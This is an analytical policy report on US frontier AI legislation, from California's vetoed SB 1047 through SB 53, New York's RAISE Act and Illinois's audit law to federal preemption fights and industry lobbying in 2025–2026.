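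Rob Sherman of Meta accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta was right that there was no agreed test for whether a model is safe, but the bill didn't require companies to pass one. Each company would have written its own protocol and been held responsible for whether it was reasonable. The drawback is that a company might have learned only in court that its protocol was inadequate. Negligence law works this way in most other industries, but they have had longer to establish what reasonable care involves.

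Critics warned that open models would disappear. Meta and some others publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the worry that liability would discourage Meta from releasing such models, which would hurt the start-ups that build on them. The most common version of the complaint was that every model would need a "kill switch", but by June the bill's shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's own control.

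The worry about liability was much better founded. The bill also required a developer to take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified, unless those people had spent enough on the changes to count as developers. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could do this. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI's own guidance implied that some 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. A company that publishes a model's weights can't stop others from doing that much fine-tuning, or from using it to remove the safeguards. Wiener insisted that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". That was true for harmless models, but the bill probably did ban open sourcing a model that could give real help with a biological weapon. The dispute is then about whether such a model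 should be available for anyone to download.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would cover start-ups because many young AI companies had raised well over $100 million. However, the $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to the money a company had raised. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law, but both the June draft and the final bill limited the developer's duties to whoever did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. It compared the threshold for computing power to export controls from the 1990s that would now apply to a smartphone. But a model also had to meet the cost threshold, and fewer models of a given size would do so as computing got cheaper. The firm's complaint that the draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning was accurate when it wrote on 2 August, and legislators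 later added a minimum of $10 million.

The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Earlier drafts of the bill required an officer to certify the company's risk assessments under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so failing to anticipate misuse would not have qualified. The compliance statement in the final bill had no perjury clause.

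The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of businesses, asked for a veto of SB 1047 because it imposed "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". That claim is hard to reconcile with the final text, whose central duty was reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence. The Chamber had a stronger case against the customer checks for cloud companies, which stayed in the bill and which Anthropic thought duplicated federal requirements.

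Andreessen Horowitz also argued, correctly, that building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks are already crimes. But the bill was meant to get companies to check whether their products would make an attack easier, and laws that punish the attacker give them little reason to do so.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic neither endorsed the bill nor opposed it outright. In July it said that it did not support the current text but would support a version with all the amendments it had proposed. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody knew which precautions worked and that officials might lock the industry into bad ones. It wanted companies to be required to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, and to be liable if a catastrophe happened and a weak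 protocol had contributed to it.

The letter gives a good reason to hold developers liable. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it, but an AI company can train its model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate how people might use their models to cause a catastrophe and to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

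Liability deters companies least in the worst cases. Anthropic suggested that companies which doubted the risk could ignore it "at their own peril", but in a pandemic other people would suffer most of the harm. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to care whether it would owe $10 billion or $100 billion.

Legislators accepted perhaps half of the list in August. They dropped the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and some of the division's powers within another agency. They limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, and removed rules on the pricing of computing power. They kept the customer checks, the broad whistleblower clause, the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before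 any harm occurred, and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design. But he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

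Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That possibility is a reason to cover more models, but Newsom left California without binding safety rules for any. The annual revision of the threshold would have partly addressed the problem, although the $100 million minimum would still have exempted a cheap but dangerous model.

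He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by setting makes sense for software that decides on loans or medical care, but it does little about weapons, since someone looking for help with a pathogen would presumably ask a general-purpose chatbot. The bill's duties also applied to the model as a whole and did not multiply with each use.

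Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. This was his best argument in 2024, when the models in question did not exist and the safety groups were relying mainly on forecasts. But much of the missing evidence would have had to come from the companies' internal tests, and the bill would have required those tests and given the state access to the results. Newsom then asked academics for advice, and in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues concluded that sound policy should draw on predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They recommended disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside assessments and a system for reporting incidents.

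Wiener summed up the governor's reasoning as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, which his office said would write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators made changes. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill in September.

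New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version aimed to prevent "critical harm", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to SB 53. The table shows the final versions.

| Duty or position | SB 1047 (veto, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
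|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes, and the plan must amount to reasonable care | Yes, for large developers, who choose most of its content | Yes, much as in SB 53 |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No; the June 2025 version had this duty |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No | Accounts conflict |
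| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only | No new protection |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | Supported the final version |
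| Anthropic | "Benefits likely outweigh its costs" | Supported | Supported the final version |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | Trade groups they belong to opposed it or sought changes | Trade groups they belong to opposed it |

WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a developer to have only one audit, when it first becomes large enough for the law to apply. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, which would be wrong if New York already required one. The law firm's account is probably more reliable.

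Most of the dropped duties would have let a court or an official decide whether a model was safe enough. SB 53 closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, a published plan and a duty to be honest about it, but omits the third, clearer liability for catastrophes. Anthropic had warned Newsom that disclosure alone might let companies announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 is somewhat stricter than disclosure alone because large developers must follow the plans they publish, but a company that promises little can comply easily. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and smaller still for one the size of Google.

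Illinois brought back audits with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, regard the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, a complaint similar to Meta's in 2024. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the auditors check whether a company has kept to its own framework. Their job is therefore less subjective than TechNet suggests, though a company with a weak framework can pass.

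The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In less than two years, OpenAI had gone from opposing a state bill with annual audits to supporting one. The Illinois law requires much less than SB 1047 would have, and the three states' rules are now so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. This greatly weakens OpenAI's earlier objection to a patchwork of state laws, although federal attempts to override those laws continued.

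### The legislators ask for more

On 3 September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems had broken into real companies' networks, the lead sponsors of all three laws jointly called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The laboratories would negotiate the framework together, outsiders would verify it, and it would hold back development until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

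This resembles the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, but with no fixed length. The legislators did not say how to measure whether safety had caught up, or what would happen if one company refused to join. Their statement also does not mention that competitors who agree to slow down together may face antitrust questions.

The sponsors were in effect admitting that their own laws were not enough. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They still wanted state, federal and international rules, and presented the framework as an addition to them, but no regulator or court could enforce it. Wiener, one of the five who signed, had complained on the day of the veto two years earlier that companies' safety promises were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the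 public.

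## The dispute over federal limits on state AI laws, May 2025 to December 2026

When Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, Republicans in Washington had been trying for more than a year to stop states from passing laws like it. Congress has enacted none of the proposals, which have become much narrower. The first would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law written for AI, while the latest would displace only state laws that protect people less than the federal one.

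### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, added section 43201(c) to the year's main budget bill. The section would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Truthout, *“Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs” Included in GOP’s Draft Budget Bill*, 2025). The ban covered far more than frontier AI, because an automated decision system can be fairly simple software, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the ban would have blocked most state AI laws without creating federal ones to replace them.

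On 19 May Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, sent congressional leaders a protest from more than 140 organisations, including the service employees' union SEIU, Public Citizen and Greenpeace. They wrote that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". They were concerned about harms ranging from unfair rents to help with biological weapons. They also disputed that rules hold back innovation, arguing that people adopt a new technology more readily when the law protects them from it, and cited the car as an example.

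The groups called the clause a "total immunity provision", which was probably an exaggeration. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a legal analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the ban as covering only state laws that were not generally applicable. On that reading, an injured person could still have sued for negligence. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the exceptions were so badly drafted that they exempted nothing, and no court ever had to decide which reading was right. The groups also made the more careful argument that, without disclosure rules written for AI, state officials often could not learn enough about a system to enforce even the general laws.

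In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had to rework the ban. The budget bill was moving under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the new wording was still a blanket ban and that it endangered $500 million in new grants and probably the whole $42.5 billion programme.

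The ban had been shortened to five years by 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws the ban would have blocked, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

Opponents of preemption have cited that vote ever since, but the idea was less unpopular than the vote suggests. Only one senator voted to keep the ban, so nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it. The Center for American Progress noted that Cruz soon pledged to bring it back.

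### Waivers, the defence bill and an executive order

In September 2025 Cruz published a plan for federal AI legislation along with the SANDBOX Act, which would waive federal rules but not state laws. A company could ask the White House's science office to exempt it from a federal regulation for two years at a time, up to ten years in all. The company would lead the assessment of its own risks, and its main duty to the public would be to give general notice that the product might be risky.

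More than 80 groups wrote to Congress against the bill on 9 December, according to CADE's *Civil society coalition urges US Congress to reject SANDBOX Act exemptions*. They especially feared that temporary waivers would become permanent. The science office would have to recommend that Congress amend or repeal the rules the office had waived, and Congress would consider the changes under a fast-track procedure. If Congress had passed both the waivers and Cruz's ban on state laws, an AI company could have escaped many federal and state rules.

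By then House Republicans had tried again to preempt state laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on 18 November. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported a moratorium, S&P Global (2025) reported. State attorneys general from both parties and more than 270 state lawmakers objected, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*. The attorneys general feared that preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks. The text of the defence bill, released on 7 December, contained no preemption.

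Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is hard to dispute, because the Constitution puts federal statutes above state law but gives no such rank to a president's policy preferences. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours preemption, also said the authority lies with Congress.

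The administration could still put pressure on the states. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over a law on AI discrimination. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a milder law that, in EPIC's view, dropped many important testing requirements.

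Federal pressure had less effect in other states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in the spring despite an industry request for a veto, and legislatures elsewhere kept passing AI laws. The pressure seems to have worked best where some local politicians already had doubts.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's original AI law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption is a real legal doctrine, but courts decide when it applies. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

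### The case for one national rule

In January 2026 more than 40 organisations signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it wrote national ones. The signatories said that existing general laws would still apply in the meantime. Most were free-market non-profits, including the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Tax Reform, and a few were trade groups, such as NetChoice.

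The signatories mainly argued that different rules in different states form a "patchwork". A company that sells nationally has to repeat the same legal work many times, and passes the cost on to its customers. Large companies can afford this, but start-ups may not. The signatories also argued that divided regulation puts the United States at a disadvantage against its global competitors, by which most people in this debate mean China.

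The letter also objected that a few states might end up setting standards for the whole country. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork, since companies that all follow California's rules have only one set to follow. The objection still raises a fair question about democracy, because Texans cannot vote for California's legislators.

For frontier developers, the worry about a few dominant states is more accurate than the worry about a patchwork. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and where they differ, a company can usually follow the strictest version. For example, a company that reports serious incidents within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. Illinois's law also stops the state's own cities from regulating AI. The $500 million revenue test spares start-ups the heaviest duties.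 An audit or a safety report costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so these laws are unlikely to decide a race with China.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on matters such as hiring, which can apply to any business that uses AI. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave another example: some laws require websites to verify users' ages while also restricting the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That conflict is real, but it has little to do with frontier safety.

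*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Trevor Wagener wrote it as chief economist of CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, among others.

Wagener attributes $39 billion of this to cheaper contractors. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent and multiplies that by the productivity gain to get a saving of 3 percent. Wagener also assumes that competition would make contractors pass on the full saving.

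The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Researchers at Penn Wharton, a budget research group, estimated that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. The federal government collects about 17.3 percent of GDP in taxes. Wagener applies that share to the extra GDP in each year and adds up the results.

The calculation has a serious flaw: it attributes to preemption all the growth that Penn Wharton estimated would come from AI. Wagener compares an official forecast that contains none of this growth with a forecast "with federal preemption" that contains all of it, which implies that none of it would happen before 2036 without preemption. Wagener does argue that adoption would slow enough to push most of the benefits past the ten-year window, but the calculation counts all of them, and the paper does not measure how long the delay would be. If preemption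 caused a fifth of the growth, to match the 20 percent assumed in the contractor calculation, the extra tax would come to about $112 billion and the total to about $151 billion.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. The estimate later more than doubled because he used different growth figures and a different method. Neither paper measures what any state law costs. The November paper counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and warns that states could go on passing two or three a year, each conflicting with another state's. It does not name two laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

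### The three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Unlike the ten-year ban, it included measures in exchange for preemption, including safety duties for frontier developers. The preemption and the new federal duties on transparency and auditing would expire together unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

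Two weeks later Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups asked Congress to reject the draft. The signatories of their letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, included unions, AI safety advocates, songwriters and campaigners against human trafficking. The groups liked some of the draft's safety provisions but wanted Congress to pass them without preemption. That may not have been possible, since preemption was a large part of what Obernolte was getting from the deal.

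The groups argued that a model's development cannot be separated from its use. They reasoned that a state law forbidding chatbots to help users build biological weapons would also regulate training, because developers would have to train their models to refuse. This slightly overstates the link, since a company can also filter a model's answers or block a user. The groups replied that the companies' own safety frameworks treat such filters as a weak last line of defence.

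Bullock largely supports them on the law. The draft defines development as what a developer does before release, including training, testing and deciding whether a model is safe enough. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, regardless of its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, while federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how they operate. A court might likewise strike down a child safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks some of these laws would survive, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

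That uncertainty is central to the groups' case. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," they wrote. A state attorney general with a small budget may decide not to bring a case if they expect years of litigation against some of the world's richest companies. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had made a similar prediction. Colorado retreated before any court had ruled, which gives the argument some support, although the legislature may have had other reasons to rewrite a contested law. The argument is strongest when a preemption clause is vague, because a clause that listed the state laws it displaced would give companies much less to litigate.

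The groups also claimed that states were the country's "only enforcers" against harm from AI. This was untrue, because six days earlier the Commerce Department had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from public use. Only the states, however, had passed safety laws for frontier developers, with published duties and penalties. The groups added that states had carefully harmonised the few regulatory laws they had passed. This is true of the three frontier laws, but much less obviously true of the 131 laws that CCIA counted.

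Bullock thought that the draft had the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption was so broad that passing it would do more harm than good. He was mainly concerned that it would block laws that states would otherwise write in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. He proposed "one-to-one" preemption instead, in which Congress would displace state rules only on subjects where it had set its own rules.

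### Section 9(b) and the change to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan moved a long way towards that idea on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on catastrophic risk with no three-year freeze. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) expressly leaves states free to protect minors, apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own agencies.

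The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, had objected to the draft's preemption but now supported the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the FRONTIER Act better than the prior proposal but still in need of critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

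Section 9 would displace the relatively mild duties that states have actually enacted, which mostly concern disclosure, audits and reports. A duty to withhold a dangerous model, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, is none of these, so the wording alone might still allow a state to impose one. A developer would surely argue that such a duty conflicted with the federal scheme. A state could not require developers to get outside approval before releasing a model, because that counts as a form of auditing under the bill. Unlike the three-year freeze, Section 9 has no expiry date.

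On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that switched to floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet available. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Doing so had become much more realistic after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections.

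A federal floor would give the industry little of what it wanted. It would spare companies only the weaker state laws, which they could probably satisfy by obeying the federal one, and leave in place the stricter laws that cause most of the expense. States could also respond to risks that Congress had not foreseen. Fiefia, who still wants a frontier law in Utah, objected to the three-year freeze for this reason, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

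### A state audit law under each proposal

How a federal limit would affect the Illinois audits depends heavily on its wording. The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. They cover the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law. Levi and colleagues explain that a company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The table assumes that Congress had passed the ten-year ban in July 2025, or passes one of the other proposals before the audits begin.

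| Proposal | Could Illinois enforce its audits? | For how long would the limit last? | Federal audits in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban | No | Until July 2035 | None |
| Three-year freeze | Almost certainly not | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | Every six months, expiring with the freeze |
| Section 9(b) | No | Indefinitely | Every year, with continuing review of the largest developers |
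| Floor | Only where they protect people more than the federal audits | Indefinitely | Probably similar to those in the July bill |

Under the ten-year ban, Illinois could have passed its law but not enforced it, and nobody else would have checked the companies. Under the Senate's version, Illinois might have kept its audits by giving up broadband money, though the Center for American Progress doubted that the wording gave states that choice.

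The three-year freeze would probably override the Illinois law, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. Trahan's office said the draft would federalise the three state frontier laws, according to Saxena, and an audit of how a company tests its models before release clearly concerns development. If Congress passed the freeze in January 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audits until January 2030, two years later than planned. The state might be able to keep checks that concerned only what a company did after release.

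Section 9(b) explicitly mentions auditing. Illinois would probably fail if it argued that its duties are not "new" because it enacted them before Congress acted. The clause stops states from enforcing such duties as well as adopting them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. Illinois would lose its own audit requirement, but its attorney general could opt in to receive the federal audit reports and help enforce the federal duty.

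A floor is harder to apply, because someone has to decide which law protects people more. Overall, the July bill is stricter than the Illinois law. Its penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, and licensed reviewers would judge whether the largest companies' precautions were good enough. But its annual audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A frontier developer that had $600 million in annual revenue and had spent $900 million on AI development over that period would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement if a court compared the laws as a whole, but could still apply it to this developer if the court compared them company by company.

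To avoid the problem, Butler has suggested that Congress pass a law as strong as the best state laws and leave the rest to ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way mainly when a company cannot obey both it and the federal rule. Illinois would then probably keep its audit requirement, because a company can undergo two audits. But Schruers wants a single standard that companies can follow in all fifty states, and two audits are the kind of duplication the industry complains about.

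Fiefia, Butler and Schruers debated these issues at the panel on 1 December, and none expressed confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If it hasn't by then, Illinois will be a month away from its first audits.

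## Lobbying, public comments and election money, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the administration invited ideas for an "AI Action Plan", and it had received more than 8,000 submissions by the middle of March. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state AI laws two months before House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on such laws. By November 2026 two rival political networks, both backed by AI money, had spent more than $110 million on elections, and companies and non-profits were accusing each other of hiding their funders.

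### Requests to the White House

The table lists the main requests of five companies. It draws on the submissions by OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025), Google's summary of its own submission, and two round-ups, Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025) and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

| Company | Rules and liability | Other main requests |
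|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A voluntary federal partnership, with protection from state rules on frontier model security for companies that join | Freedom to train on copyrighted works; chip exports to more countries |
| Google | Preemption of state rules on frontier development; no responsibility for users' misuse | Access to data for "fair learning"; more energy |
| Meta | No restrictions on open models; warned that differing state rules raise costs | An executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use |
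| Microsoft | Laws against deepfake fraud | A modernised power grid; publicly funded data for training |
| Anthropic | Compulsory national security tests, if the evidence came to justify them | Tighter chip exports; 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |

OpenAI proposed liability protections, including exemption from state rules on frontier safety, for companies that gave the Commerce Department information and access on a "purely voluntary" basis. It cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules, though Governor Newsom had vetoed that bill more than five months earlier. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress, and critics later made the same point against Trump's executive order.

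Google wanted protection from liability too. "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users," it wrote, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Developers would instead supply documentation to the businesses that deploy their models. This makes sense when the customer is a hospital, which can read the documentation and has its own legal duties. But it does little to stop a person from getting help with a pathogen, since only the developer can train the model to refuse.

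Anthropic's submission differed from the others. The company asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and to build the staff and classified computing facilities needed to test any powerful model. It also reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because it presented AI risks to the administration as national security issues. Platformer also counted the word "safety" only once in OpenAI's and Google's submissions. OpenAI's contains it at least three times, but once in the institute's name and twice in reference to policy abroad.

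OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted to train on copyrighted work without needing permission. AI companies disagreed about a January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, though Microsoft also wanted more money for enforcement. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on countries in the second tier.

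OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had nearly matched American models. OpenAI argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that strict rules at home therefore give China an advantage. In its section on preemption, OpenAI counted 781 state bills but did not estimate how much any of them would slow it down.

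In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks three assumptions behind this argument: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and asks why anyone would give up oversight permanently for an advantage that lasts months. OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same shrinking gap. A thin lead is easier to lose, so the dispute depends on how much delay a particular rule would cause. A long ban on training could well end the United States' lead, while publishing a safety plan would not.

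Competition with China can also be a reason for oversight. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user's malicious intent was clear, and concluded that the government must be able to test foreign and domestic models quickly.

The public-interest groups mostly asked for protection from AI systems or from the companies that sell them. CAIDP, the Washington non-profit that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about GPT-4, wanted federal oversight of developers' safety protocols and "red lines" against systems that violate civil rights. Encode wanted the government to designate frontier models as critical infrastructure, which would bring them under existing rules on reporting cyber incidents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it was "reckless and dangerous" for agencies to automate decisions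 about people and asked them to consult the public first.

These groups sometimes agreed with the industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted federal standards for managing AI risk to stay voluntary, but also asked for steps, some of them regulatory, to protect individual rights. EFF opposed both licensing AI and expanding copyright, and on both subjects it was closer to the companies than to many of its usual allies. CAIDP and Anthropic both wanted to save the AI Safety Institute.

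The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Georgetown Law describes the plan's commitment to deregulation as vague but firm, and calls its failure to mention fair use a "surprising snub" to the industry. The plan told the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", which Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) describes as good news for Microsoft. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* credits experts' comments for the plan's support for testing models and for research on controlling them. Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its own, but still wanted transparency standards and strict export controls.

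The companies' submissions may not have changed anyone's mind. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, before the companies made their requests, so they were largely asking the administration to do what it already wanted.

### The People's AI Action Plan and the concentration of power

A few days before the White House released its plan, more than 90 groups launched the *People's AI Action Plan* to counter it. The AI Now Institute published the launch statement and the list of members, which include SEIU, the teachers' union AFT, Public Citizen, EPIC, Friends of the Earth and the Writers Guild of America East. The list also includes the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter, but not the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or Encode. The two camps had already worked together on particular bills by then.

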